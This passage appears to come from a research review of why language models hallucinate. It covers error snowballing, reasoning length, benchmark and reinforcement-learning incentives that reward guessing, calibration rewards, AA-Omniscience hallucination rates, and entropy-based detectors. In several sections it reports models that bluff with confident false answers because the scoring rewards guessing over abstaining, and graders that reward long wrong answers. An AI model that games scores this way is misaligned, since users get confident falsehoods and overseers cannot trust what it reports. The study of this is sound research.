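The test design probably exaggerates the results. All the numbers in the first set were prime, and none of the senators or routes existed, so a habit of starting with "No" on the first set and "Yes" on the others could account for many of the errors. The justifications in the follow-up were all false, so a model inclined to reply "No" would have seemed good at recognising its mistakes.

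Prompting the models to reason before answering reduced errors much more than raising the temperature did. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question reduced GPT-4's error rate from 83 to 4 per cent and ChatGPT's from 60 to 9 per cent. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.9 reduced GPT-4's error rate only from 83.4 to 81.7 per cent.

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, tested whether models withdraw such errors without prompting. They asked three small models questions such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City", and kept the wrong answers that the model contradicted when asked separately. One was Hillary Clinton, who was born in Chicago. When the models continued writing, they withdrew between 1.5 and 26 per cent of these answers, depending on the model and the type of question.

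Yang and Jia then steered the models to test the cause. They found a direction in the hidden state that separates right from wrong answers to other questions, and moved the hidden state along it at the last token of the answer. Moving it towards "wrong" made the models withdraw over 70 per cent of answers, and moving it towards "right" stopped nearly all withdrawals. The hidden state's position along this direction also predicted withdrawals much better than the models' uncertainty did.

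An early error doesn't always spread. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write biographies, then falsified the first sentence, for example by changing Harrison Ford's date of birth, and had the model write the rest again. The later sentences were 91.2 per cent accurate after a false opening and 90.8 per cent after the original one. Longer biographies were less accurate, but the researchers attribute this mainly to the model running out of facts it knows well. The rest of a biography doesn't have to support a false birth date. Snowballing may depend on later text having to support the error, as when a model wrongly says a number isn't prime and then has to give a false factorisation.

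Repeating an error several times has a stronger effect, and it does lower entropy. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) planted wrong answers to difficult science questions as a model's own earlier replies, then drew 50 new answers to each question. With four options, the entropy of the answers is at most 2 bits. For Gemma 2 9B, it was 0.86 bits with no planted answers, 0.46 after two, 0.20 after five and 0 after ten. After ten planted errors, 75 to 99 per cent of the wrong answers from the seven models tested repeated the planted one. Larger models were also vulnerable. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost an average of over a third of their accuracy on spatial problems.

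### Whether long reasoning corrects early errors

Reasoning models write out their reasoning at length before they reply, which gives them a chance to find an early error and drop it. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues had models keep a running total over many turns and planted errors in the record of earlier turns. Reasoning models were unaffected, but models without written reasoning made more new mistakes as the planted errors increased, and the larger ones were no more resistant.

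Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Contextual Drag* that reasoning models are less robust when the error is a complete line of argument. They gave eleven models a wrong draft solution and told them to check it first. On hard problems from maths competitions, most of the open models lost 10 to 20 percentage points of accuracy. On one set of problems, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell from 52 to 18 per cent, while GPT-5's fell only from 88.8 to 88.1 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro's stayed at 98.8 per cent. Telling the open models that the draft was wrong did not restore their accuracy. In a number puzzle, the solutions they wrote after seeing the wrong draft were also closer to it in structure than those they wrote without it.

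Models can also get stuck on their own errors. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) examined 484 wrong answers to maths problems by four open models and classed 89 per cent as cases in which an early mistake trapped the rest of the reasoning. Because the sample contains only failures, it doesn't show how often models recover. In *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025), a model corrected or rejected 74 per cent of the errors in material supplied to it and adopted the rest.

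For factual questions, the benefit of reasoning depends on whether the model has stored the fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of facts that models had stored but couldn't recall directly, and at most 20 per cent of facts they hadn't stored. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) identified two reasons for the gain. The first is extra computation. Replacing the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with "Let me think", repeated many times, raised its accuracy from 20.6 per cent without reasoning to 26.2 per cent. The second is that generating related facts helps the model recall the answer. For example, the model correctly named the tenth king of Nepal after listing the earlier ones.

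But a related fact can be false. When all the facts in the reasoning were true, 41.4 per cent of final answers were correct, compared with 26.4 per cent when at least one fact was false. Some of this gap arises because hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong final answers. A smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared different attempts at the same question.

Reasoning for longer brings little further benefit. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) varied the length of reasoning in 14 models. Accuracy mostly stayed flat, and false answers often increased. For GPT-OSS-20B, the rate of false answers rose by 25 percentage points on one set of questions, and 95 per cent of the new false answers were to questions that the model had declined to answer when it reasoned for less time. In one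 case, its reasoning went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005", supported by invented details, and the year was wrong. A few models gave fewer false answers with more reasoning; Grok-3 mini did so mostly because it abstained more.

The researchers also prove a limit on what reasoning can add:

error rate ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂ m

Here I is the information, in bits, that the trained model holds about the answer, m is the number of equally likely answers, and abstentions count as errors. For an unknown birthday, I is 0 and m is 365, so the error rate is at least 88 per cent however long the model reasons. The bound is loose, since a guess would be wrong 99.7 per cent of the time, but it shows that reasoning can't supply information the model doesn't hold. A search tool can, and with one, longer reasoning raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy on difficult research questions from 41 to 53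 per cent and halved its false answers.

### Does choosing a word create the falsehood?

Picking a date at random removes 8.51 bits of uncertainty about which date the text will contain, but it gives no information about when the person was born. If the entropy claim is read as a claim about word choice, it therefore explains why a guess is worded as confidently as a learned fact, but not why the guess is false.

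Sampling itself causes some errors, when the most probable answer is right but the model picks a different one. Lowering the temperature lowers the entropy and reduces these errors, whereas the entropy claim implies that lower entropy should increase them.

Snowballing is better evidence for the claim, because an early commitment can lead to further falsehoods and repeated answers lower the entropy of later ones. However, Nam and colleagues found that entropy also fell when the answers planted in the conversation were correct. Lower entropy made the models more consistent with the conversation, whether those answers were right or wrong.

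Sampling also works the same way for answers and abstentions. If a model gives the opening of "I don't know" a probability of 0.9, sampling at a temperature of 1 will produce it nine times in ten, and greedy decoding will produce it every time. Post-training can raise or lower that probability.

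## How later training and scoring reward guessing

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. If a correct answer earns one point and any other reply, including "I don't know", earns nothing, a model that doesn't know someone's birthday should guess a date, which earns 1/365 of a point on average. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best reply under this scoring, whatever the test-taker believes, because at least one of the finitely many possible replies is right and so at least one has some chance of earning the point. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring version of a model will therefore tend to keep one that guesses.

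### How large a penalty makes guessing unprofitable

Suppose a test subtracts L points for each wrong answer and still gives nothing for an abstention. An answer with probability c of being right then earns, on average,

c − L × (1 − c)

The expected score from answering is above zero only if the model's confidence, c, is greater than L / (1 + L), where L is the penalty for a wrong answer, so the model should answer only above that threshold. A penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50 per cent, a penalty of 3 at 75 per cent and a penalty of 9 at 90 per cent. A penalty of 1/364 of a point is enough to cancel the expected gain from a blind guess at a birthday.

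A test can create the same incentive by giving partial credit for abstaining. Scores of 1 for a right answer, 0.75 for an abstention and 0 for an error favour the same choices as scores of 1, 0 and −3, because adding 3 to each score in the second set and then dividing by 4 gives the first set.

No single penalty for wrong answers suits every question. Expanding an acronym incorrectly does little harm, but a wrong answer about how many people a lift can carry could be dangerous. Anthropic has used a net score that subtracts 1 point for each wrong answer, which still rewards any guess that is more likely right than wrong.

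Even a small penalty can change which model comes out ahead. Kalai and colleagues gave two OpenAI models the 4,326 short factual questions of a benchmark called SimpleQA:

| Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | No answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |

o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it made nearly four times as many errors. A penalty of more than about 0.08 of a point per error would put GPT-5-mini ahead. The researchers then told both models that errors carried no penalty and that they should always make their best guess. GPT-5-mini left only 1.5 per cent of the questions unanswered, and its accuracy rose to 21.8 per cent, compared with 20.2 for o4-mini. It had scored lower at first because it abstained, even though it could answer at least as many questions correctly.

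### What popular benchmarks reward

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks that made up four prominent leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine of them give practically no credit for abstaining. These nine include multiple-choice science exams, competition mathematics, Humanity's Last Exam (a set of 2,500 expert-level questions) and SWE-bench, which tests whether models can repair real software. SWE-bench gives a failed repair the same score as an admission of uncertainty.

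The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply that has problems such as hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below an invented answer. Language models also grade some of the other benchmarks, and they sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, which also rewards bluffing.

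Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, which was above 70 per cent for most models. Calibration error doesn't measure hallucination, since a well-calibrated model can still give mostly false answers.

The review shows what these tests reward, but not that the incentive affects how models behave. That effect is a reasonable inference, since OpenAI and Google publish results on many of these benchmarks. GPT-5-mini shows that a developer can still release a model that often abstains, even though abstaining lowers its accuracy.

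### Telling the model what an error costs

Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring rule in the question itself. They tested the idea in February 2026 on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also gave each model a simple way to reduce hallucination, which was to answer each question twice and judge whether the answers agreed. If they did, the model gave the first answer. Otherwise, it abstained.

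The table gives each model's score without the check and then with it. A score of 1 would mean that every answer was right.

| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Accuracy, "no penalty" stated | Score, penalty of 1 stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
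| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

When the question didn't state the rule, the check lowered accuracy in all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the question stated the rule, the check raised every score. The middle column is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers changed the check for that condition so that the model chose the better of its two answers and never abstained.

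Stating a penalty also changed the models' behaviour without the check. With a penalty of 1, Grok 4 scored 0.02 when the researchers didn't mention the penalty and 0.22 when they did. The models abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by declining every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75 per cent of the model's answers were right, although the stated penalty made answering worthwhile only above 75 per cent confidence.

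The experiment varied prompts and did no training, so it doesn't show how much training with open rubrics would improve a model. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that ordinary tests have the advantage of resembling real use more closely, since users rarely state how confident they want a model to be.

### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Scoring affects a model more directly when it serves as the reward in reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring replies more probable. The grader may be a program that checks answers, or another network trained to predict which replies people prefer. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the algorithm maximises

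average reward − β × KL divergence of the trained model from the starting model

where β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the best possible result. Let p₀(y) be the starting model's probability for a reply y, p(y) the trained model's, and R(y) the reward. Raising p(y) slightly changes the objective at a rate of

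R(y) − β × (ln [p(y) / p₀(y)] + 1)

At the maximum, this rate is the same for every reply. Otherwise, moving a little probability from a reply with a lower rate to one with a higher rate would improve the total. Setting the rate equal to a constant and solving for p(y) gives

p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(R(y) / β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies each reply's starting probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales. Physicists know this form as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, as *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes.

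A made-up example shows how this affects abstention. A model is asked for an unknown birthday. It starts with half its probability on "I don't know" and spreads the other half evenly over the 365 dates. The grader gives 1 point for any date and 0 for "I don't know", as a grader might if it favoured definite answers and couldn't check them. With β = 0.5, training multiplies the weight of each date by exp(2), or 7.39. The dates' combined weight rises from 0.5 to 3.69, while "I don't know" stays at 0.5. Dividing that 0.5 by the total weight of 4.19 gives "I don't know" a probability of 12 per cent.

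The next table compares this reward with two others at the same β. The last two rows cover the case where nothing in the question helps the model tell the right date from the wrong ones, so every date earns the same reward on average.

| Reward | "I don't know" (%) | False date (%) | Entropy over answers (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50 | 50 | 5.3 |
| 1 for any date | 12 | 88 | 8.0 |
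| 1 for the right date only | 50 | 50 | 5.3 |
| 1 for the right date, −1 for a wrong one | 88 | 12 | 1.6 |

Rewarding a model for giving any date, right or wrong, increases both hallucination and entropy, and penalising wrong dates reduces both. This is because guesses are spread over 365 dates, while "I don't know" is a single reply. The entropy claim, however, requires hallucination and entropy to move in opposite directions.

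Rewarding only the right date does little harm in the table because a guess earns just 1/365 of a point on average, which is small compared with a β of 0.5. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.001, the same reward reduces abstention from 50 to 6 per cent, and with no penalty the best policy never abstains.

### Why reinforcement learning usually lowers entropy

The dates stay evenly spread in this example because they all earn the same reward. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that the formula preserves the ratios between the probabilities of equally rewarded replies but turns small differences in reward into huge differences in probability. At β = 0.001, if one reply earns 0.01 more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows about 22,000-fold. If the grader gave one date a slightly higher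 reward, the model would end up naming that date almost every time. Its entropy would fall nearly to zero, but it would be wrong about as often as before.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the narrowing to maximising average reward, which the KL penalty only opposes. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that training for reward alone can put much of a model's probability on single outputs.

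Narrowing can also make a model more accurate. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.3 to the right answer to a question and 0.07 to each of ten wrong answers. If the grader knows the right answer and gives it 1 point, training at β = 0.5 raises its probability to 0.76. Entropy falls from 3.2 to 1.6 bits, and the error rate falls from 70 to 24 per cent. Lower entropy can therefore come with more or fewer falsehoods, depending on which replies earn the reward.

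Researchers use the term "entropy collapse" for a large fall in token entropy during reinforcement learning. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) examined eleven open models trained without a KL penalty. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, the models' entropy fell by 73 per cent and they made 76 per cent of their eventual performance gain. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a recent case in which a model's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps as it learned to use a search tool.

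The cause is a feedback loop. If the tokens that a model already favours also tend to earn above-average rewards, each update makes them more probable still. The model then tries fewer alternatives, so it has fewer chances to discover a better one. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* fits the relationship with the equation

performance = b − a × exp(entropy)

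where a and b are constants for each training run. Performance rises as entropy falls, up to a ceiling of b − a when the entropy reaches zero. In these runs, lower entropy went with better answers, although the tasks had answers that a program could check.

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, found that a model doesn't have to lose entropy to gain accuracy. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, on about 17,000 problems. In one run they added a bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting level. Entropy dropped at first, then recovered and stayed near that level, and final accuracy on a set of competition problems was higher than in the run without the bonus. Over training, lower entropy went with higher scores on programming problems but lower scores on a test of following instructions.

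The same study has some of the best evidence that falling entropy does harm. Before reinforcement learning, the model generally gave its correct solutions higher probabilities per token than its incorrect ones. Afterwards, both probabilities were higher and closer together, so they were a poorer guide to whether a solution was right. When Jin and colleagues changed the training objective to lower entropy, the model became more overconfident. Changing it to raise entropy reduced the overconfidence.

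Part of this result is true almost by definition, because a model with low token entropy gives high probabilities to the tokens it picks. The narrowing gap is more informative, because it suggests that entropy collapse removes a warning sign of some errors. But the model's accuracy also improved during training, so the experiment links low entropy to misplaced confidence, not to more false answers.

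### How reasoning training removes refusals

When every training question has an answer, "I don't know" never earns a reward. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, studied how this affects four small open models. They trained the models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, then tested them on unsolvable ones. They made these by having OpenAI's o3-mini remove or obscure essential information in ordinary problems. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 300 and judged 87 per cent of the changes successful.

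In one problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard and erases one, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. The original problem states that the numbers start at 1, which makes it possible to work out which number was erased. Without that detail, a model with ordinary training assumed there were 18 numbers and answered that the erased number was 37.

All four models refused far less often after ordinary training. Shi and colleagues then replaced 10 per cent of the training problems with unsolvable ones and rewarded "I don't know" on those. The table gives the percentage of unanswerable questions that each model refused:

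| Model | Maths, ordinary training | Maths, with unsolvable problems | General questions, ordinary training | General questions, with unsolvable problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 73 | 1 | 94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2 | 90 | 9 | 99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 | 75 | 1 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 | 1 | 16 | 35 |

The change worked in three of the four models and carried over from mathematics to general questions such as "where are all aliens located?" It modestly reduced accuracy on solvable problems. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 90 to 88 per cent on school mathematics and from 55 to 47 per cent on a set of 40 competition problems.

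This training teaches a model to spot flawed questions. It helps less when a question has an answer the model doesn't know, such as an obscure person's birthday. "I don't know" still gets zero reward in that case, the same as a wrong answer, so the model still has an incentive to guess.

### Fine-tuning on facts the model doesn't know

Fine-tuning on example conversations can have a similar effect without any reward. The people who write the examples may state facts that the model never learned in pretraining. Training on these examples then teaches the model to give confident answers to questions it has no basis for answering.

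The birthday case shows why guessing is easier to learn than the facts. A model that puts half its probability on "I don't know" and spreads the rest evenly over 365 dates gives each date a probability of 1/730, so the date in an example has a surprise of 9.51 bits. If the model stops abstaining on birthday questions, the surprise falls to 8.51 bits. The model gets this 1-bit reduction on every such example without learning anyone's birthday. Removing the other 8.51 bits requires storing each person's date separately. On questions about people who aren't in the examples, abstention also falls from 50 per cent to zero, and the entropy over answers rises from 5.3 to 8.5 bits.

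In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues fine-tuned a model on both new facts and examples that agreed with what it already knew. The model learned the new facts much more slowly, and its tendency to hallucinate increased in proportion as it learned them. Stopping the training early limited this increase, because the model had learned few of the new facts by then.

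Developers can avoid teaching a model to guess by first testing what it knows, then using "I don't know" as the example answer for questions it gets wrong. This works less well for the errors caused by strong associations that Cheang and colleagues studied.

### Rewards that include calibration

Another approach leaves the model free to guess but rewards it for stating how likely the guess is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model write an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and used the reward

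correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have used since the 1950s. A right answer with full confidence earns 1, a wrong answer with full confidence earns −1, and a wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0.

If an answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, where it is p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting the true probability that it is right. For a blind guess at a birthday, it should name a date and give a confidence of 1/365.

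Some measures of calibration would not work in place of the Brier score. With the logarithmic loss, an answer with an even chance of being right scores at most 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with a stated confidence of zero, scores 0. The model would therefore score higher by giving a deliberately wrong answer than by making an honest attempt.

Damani and colleagues compared this reward with an ordinary one for correctness alone. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs from many of the questions. They then tested the models on HotpotQA and on six other sets of questions. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy:

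| Model | HotpotQA accuracy (%) | HotpotQA calibration error | Other tests, accuracy (%) | Other tests, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.21 |

Ordinary training reduced the calibration error on HotpotQA, mainly because the model became more accurate while remaining highly confident. On the other tests its accuracy barely changed and its calibration got worse. Its stated confidence was no better than guessing at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.50. The combined reward raised the AUROC to 0.69 on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy.

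Later work builds on the same score. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses while reasoning, and *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) trains a model to report its uncertainty on trivia questions. These rewards still don't favour abstaining, because even a poor guess earns slightly more than nothing. But an application can withhold any answer whose stated confidence is below the threshold L / (1 + L).

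### How often current models guess

The AA-Omniscience benchmark measures guessing directly. Artificial Analysis, the company that runs it, gives 1 point for a right answer, subtracts 1 for a wrong one and gives 0 for an abstention. *AA-Omniscience*, by Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that when the benchmark launched in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly.

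The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The formula excludes right answers. The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one, so it is closer to a guessing rate than to the share of all replies that are false.

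In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), Artificial Analysis reported rates of 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon. The effort setting controls how long a model reasons. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), it reported 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. On the current version of the test, Gemini 4 Carbon's rate at medium effort is 4 per cent. The lower rate at medium effort fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that longer reasoning can turn abstentions into false answers, although the 11 per cent may come from a different version of the questions.

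A very knowledgeable model can have a high rate. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the current test, at 79 per cent, and the highest net score, at 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model answers about 12 per cent of the questions wrongly. That is about 57 per cent of the 21 per cent it doesn't get right.

Which model is better depends on how serious an error is. A hypothetical, more cautious model might get 40 per cent of the questions right and have a hallucination rate of 4 per cent, so that it answers 2.4 per cent of all the questions wrongly. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, Fable scores 67 and the cautious model about 38. With a penalty of 9, Fable scores −29 and the cautious model 18.

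Hallucination rates from different tests are hard to compare because they depend on how hard the questions are and on whether right answers count in the denominator. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reports that OpenAI changed its stated hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra from 4.2 per cent to 2 per cent. Artificial Analysis measured 51 per cent for the same model, but this need not conflict with OpenAI's figures.

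All these models predict text and sample from their predictions, so those steps can't explain why one model guesses on 4 per cent of the questions it fails to get right and another on 59 per cent. Differences in post-training are the most likely cause, though developers don't publish enough detail to confirm it. The two rates also aren't fully comparable, because the questions that a more accurate model fails to get right are a harder set.

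The rate can also change quickly within one company's models. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had a rate of 88 per cent on the original test, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, compared with 4 to 11 per cent for the Gemini 4 models. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate fell from 92 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for its GPT-6 Astra. Accuracy did not fall, so the newer model gave far fewer wrong answers.

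## How well entropy and energy scores detect hallucinations

If entropy and falsehood are linked, measuring entropy should help tell false answers from true ones. Researchers have built many detectors on this idea. A detector gives each answer a suspicion score. Researchers usually judge detectors by AUROC, on which random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

Most of these detectors treat high entropy as a sign of hallucination. But if models hallucinated because of a drive to reduce uncertainty, we would expect their false answers to have low entropy.

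### Semantic entropy, step by step

Suppose a user asks a model for an obscure person's birthday. To compute semantic entropy, the software first samples several answers at a temperature above zero, ten in this example. Five give 3 July in various wordings, three give 12 March and two give 9 October.

The software then groups the answers by meaning, typically using a second language model to check whether two answers imply each other. "She was born on 3 July" and "Her birthday is July 3rd" imply each other, so they go in the same group. "She was born on 3 July" implies "She was born in July", but the reverse doesn't hold, so those two go in different groups.

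The last step is to compute the entropy of the groups' shares:

−(0.5 log₂ 0.5 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2) = 1.49 bits

If nine of the ten answers gave the same date, the entropy would be 0.47 bits, and if all ten did, it would be zero. The software flags the answer if the entropy is above a chosen threshold. Some versions weight each answer by its probability instead of counting it once. For each answer, they multiply the probabilities of its tokens and divide by the total for all ten answers, then add up the results within each group.

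Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, point out that the usual way of grouping answers by meaning is sensitive to the order of the answers and to mistakes about which ones mean the same thing. If the software split the five answers that give 3 July into groups of three and two, the entropy would rise from 1.49 to 1.97 bits, although the model's answers hadn't changed. Li and Du's method lets an answer belong partly to several groups. Entropy can also be high because a question has many right answers. If a user asks for a politician born in New York City and ten samples name ten different people, the semantic entropy is 3.32 bits even if all ten are correct.

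Farquhar and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that semantic entropy detected arbitrary errors better than simpler measures of uncertainty, and it has since been a standard comparison for new detectors. *HalluField* (Vu, Tran and colleagues, 2025) tested it on nine open models and four question sets. Averaged over all 36 combinations, its AUROC was 0.78, compared with 0.72 for an entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning. The difference was largest on biomedical questions (0.78 and 0.68) and almost disappeared on questions people had typed into Google (0.73 and 0.72).

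### A score that needs only one answer

Semantic entropy is slow. In Vu and colleagues' tests, processing the sampled answers took about 41 seconds per question, not counting the time to generate them. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) proposes a faster method, the Calibrated Entropy Score, which uses the token entropies of a single answer.

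The method first collects token entropies from answers that a judge has marked as correct. This collection shows how unusual any given entropy is. For a new answer, the software finds the average and the highest token entropy, and works out what share of the collection lies at or below each. The score is

√(share for the average × share for the highest)

If the average is higher than 70 per cent of the collection and the highest value is higher than 99 per cent, the score is √(0.70 × 0.99), or 0.83. Including the highest value helps because a guess may affect only one or two tokens, and averaging over the whole sentence would dilute their entropy. If most answers are right, the method also works without a judge, using entropies collected from all answers, right or wrong.

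Villani and colleagues tested the score on ten models and eight sets of questions, with 500 answers for each of the 80 combinations. It ranked among the best of 17 methods, including several that need many samples. But its advantage over perplexity, a much older score based on the model's average surprise at the tokens it chose, was tiny in the two models that the researchers present as representative:

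| Model | Calibrated Entropy Score | Perplexity | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.665 | 0.660 | 0.637 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.678 | 0.674 | 0.578 |

These AUROCs are averages over the eight sets of questions. The AUROC on any single set is uncertain by several hundredths, so the first two columns are practically equal. Villani and colleagues measured the AUROCs on the same answers they used to build the collection, which may slightly inflate their score.

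The study shows a weak statistical link between entropy and error across many models. Token entropies differed significantly between right and wrong answers in 72 of the 80 combinations. After the researchers removed the difference in averages, the distributions still differed significantly in shape in all 80. But the two distributions mostly overlapped. Even at the entropy level where they differed most, the share of tokens below that level typically differed by only 10 percentage points. The link is weaker still for answers shorter than about ten tokens, because there are few tokens to measure.

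### Why a repeated falsehood looks reliable

When a model gives the same wrong birthday for a person ten times, all ten answers fall into one group with a share of 1. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the semantic entropy is zero, just as it would be if the model had repeated the right date ten times. The calculation compares the answers only with one another. Drawing a thousand samples instead of ten would measure the model's probabilities more precisely, but it would not show whether the birthday is correct.

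This can happen even when a model isn't completely certain. If it assigns a wrong date a probability of 0.95, ten independent draws will all produce that date about 60 per cent of the time.

Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, measured how often unanimous answers are wrong. They asked two models trivia questions in English and short factual questions in Chinese, and looked only at the questions for which all the sampled answers had the same meaning:

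| Model | English questions, unanimous answers wrong (%) | Chinese questions, unanimous answers wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 25 | 44 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B | 14 | 23 |

Semantic entropy can't separate any of these errors from correct answers, so its AUROC on these questions is exactly 0.5.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Delusions of Large Language Models*, compared models of different sizes. They counted an error as a "delusion" if the model's confidence in it was above its average confidence in its correct answers. They measured confidence in several ways, including the share of samples that agreed with the answer and the probability of the answer's tokens. The table shows their results on trivia questions:

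| Model | Questions answered wrongly (%) | Errors that were high-confidence, by agreement (%) | Errors that were high-confidence, by probability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 46.1 | 17.1 | 31.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 32.1 | 20.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 24.7 | 41.9 | 23.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.8 | 20.1 | 25.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.4 | 53.2 | 32.2 |

The larger Llama model made fewer errors than the smaller one, but more than half of them were high-confidence when measured by agreement. High-confidence errors rose from 5.8 per cent of all questions in the smaller Llama model to 9.2 per cent in the larger one, while in the Qwen models they fell from 12.8 to 10.4 per cent. In both families, the proportion of errors that were high-confidence was greater in the larger model. On a second set of questions, that proportion rose with size in the Llama models but fell in the Qwen models. The cut-off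 for high confidence depends on each model's own correct answers, so the percentages don't refer to one fixed level of confidence.

Fewer errors count as high-confidence when several measures must agree, but some still do. Xu and colleagues combined agreement, token probability and the model's own estimate of whether its answer was true, and still classed 44 per cent of Llama 3.3 70B's errors as high-confidence.

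Errors in the training text are one source of this false confidence. In experiments with artificial data, Xu and colleagues found that high-confidence errors became more common as false information in the training data became more frequent and more consistent. If many documents give the same wrong birthday for someone, a model that predicts text well will repeat it with low entropy. Strong associations, such as the one between Obama and Chicago, can also cause confident errors, even when every document is accurate.

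### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

In the cases above, the model may never have learned the right answer. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for confident errors on questions that a model could answer. They selected questions that it answered correctly every time, with both greedy decoding and random sampling. They then put new text before each question and kept the cases where the model now answered incorrectly.

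One added text was a child's request for help with a school project. The other described two students taking a test and contained deliberate spelling mistakes. It also included advice to guess rather than leave a question blank, and following that advice may have caused some of the errors.

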